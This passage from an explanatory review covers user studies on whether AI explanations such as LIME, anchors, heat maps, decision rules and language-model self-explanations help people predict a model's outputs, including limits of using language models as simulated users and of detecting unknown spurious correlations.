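Anchors differ from LIME in both content and format, so the 2018 study can't show which difference helped. Many students said that anchors were easier to apply than LIME's weights, which they had to combine.

A simulation in the same paper suggests that LIME's weights were informative and that the main problem was knowing when to rely on them. Ribeiro and colleagues programmed artificial users to apply explanations to new cases in three tabular datasets. Users who applied LIME's weights to every case were right 66 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and model. When they answered only if LIME's estimated probability passed a suitable threshold, they were as precise as users with anchors, and neither method consistently covered more cases. Real users couldn't copy this strategy, because the best threshold varied from 67 to 91 percent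 and finding it required the test answers.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) separated format from accuracy more directly in *Rules or Weights?*. They gave 340 people either a decision tree or a set of linear weights and chose test cases so that both formats agreed with the model 90 percent of the time. For a model that classified mushrooms, people were right in 78.7 percent of cases with the rules in view and 65.6 percent with the weights in view. When they had to remember the rules, their accuracy fell to 63.9 percent. For a model that rated wine, people working from memory were right in 72.3 percent of cases with weights and 63.9 percent with rules.

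Format therefore affects how well people predict a model's output, even when two explanations are equally accurate. Which format works better depends on the model and on whether the explanation stays visible. These explanations described a whole model instead of one prediction, so the figures don't apply directly to anchors and LIME. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not take part, so ordinary users might do worse.

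In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct explanations were while keeping their format the same. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had supposedly classified by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. All groups saw similar-looking heat maps that highlighted part of each curve, but the highlighted part overlapped with the correct stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. The groups' average accuracy was 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 percent respectively, where guessing would give 50 percent.

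More accurate explanations clearly helped people predict what the model would do, although the difference between the top two groups could be due to chance. Even with perfect heat maps, some people did very well while others did about as well as guessing. Baer and colleagues also found that some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so good predictions don't prove that someone has understood the model.

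Faithfulness scores may not identify the explanations that help people most. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and found that the usefulness of attribution methods varied widely across three scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, that study found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's predictions. But the methods it compared also differed in how complicated their heat maps looked, which could have hidden a link.

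### Confidence is a poor guide

Asking people whether an explanation helped would be much easier than testing them, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions of the model's output. Their participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

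Explanations that a language model writes about its own answers may raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to edited questions. When people saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth see this as evidence that the explanations help, but the accuracy gain, 14 more correct answers out of 700, is small compared with the rise in confidence. Sometimes a plausible detail in the explanation led people to abandon a correct prediction.

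Some researchers replace human participants with language models, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give good reasons to distrust this method. They asked language models to predict the labels of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of the classifiers' labels were wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50 percent. On several datasets, a language model scored above 70 percent without seeing any explanations or examples, apparently because it solved the task itself and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations, including LIME's, usually changed the scores little.

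When the label names were hidden, the best explanation just named the predicted class, which told people what the hidden labels meant but nothing about how the classifier worked. Hong and Roth's results also count against substituting language models for people, since their language-model judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60 percent of the time.

### Can people spot a reliance they didn't expect?

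People often want explanations because a model might rely on something that nobody has thought to check. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested this by training models to rely on misleading signals. Only one of the two groups of practitioners in its user study was told about possible signals. The paper concludes that explanations can expose reliance on a visible signal if the practitioner already knows about it, but that the methods it tested could not reliably reveal reliance on an unknown one.

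*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may be able to detect unknown signals, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this task. A high score would show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a person would notice it.

Our hand-written classifier shows how a person could see an anchor and still predict the wrong label. Suppose someone sees the anchor "good" for "good food" and has to predict how the classifier will label "not good food". Taken literally, the anchor implies a positive label, which is the label the classifier gives. Many people would still answer "negative", because they expect a sentiment classifier to understand negation. To predict correctly, they would have to trust the anchor over their own reading of the text.

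The hotel review results are somewhat encouraging. People can identify fake reviews only about 60 percent of the time, so they had few firm expectations about which words a classifier would use. Those who saw the word lists still learned to use unfamiliar associations. But they had to be shown these associations directly, and highlighting from LIME or Integrated Gradients did not produce the same benefit.
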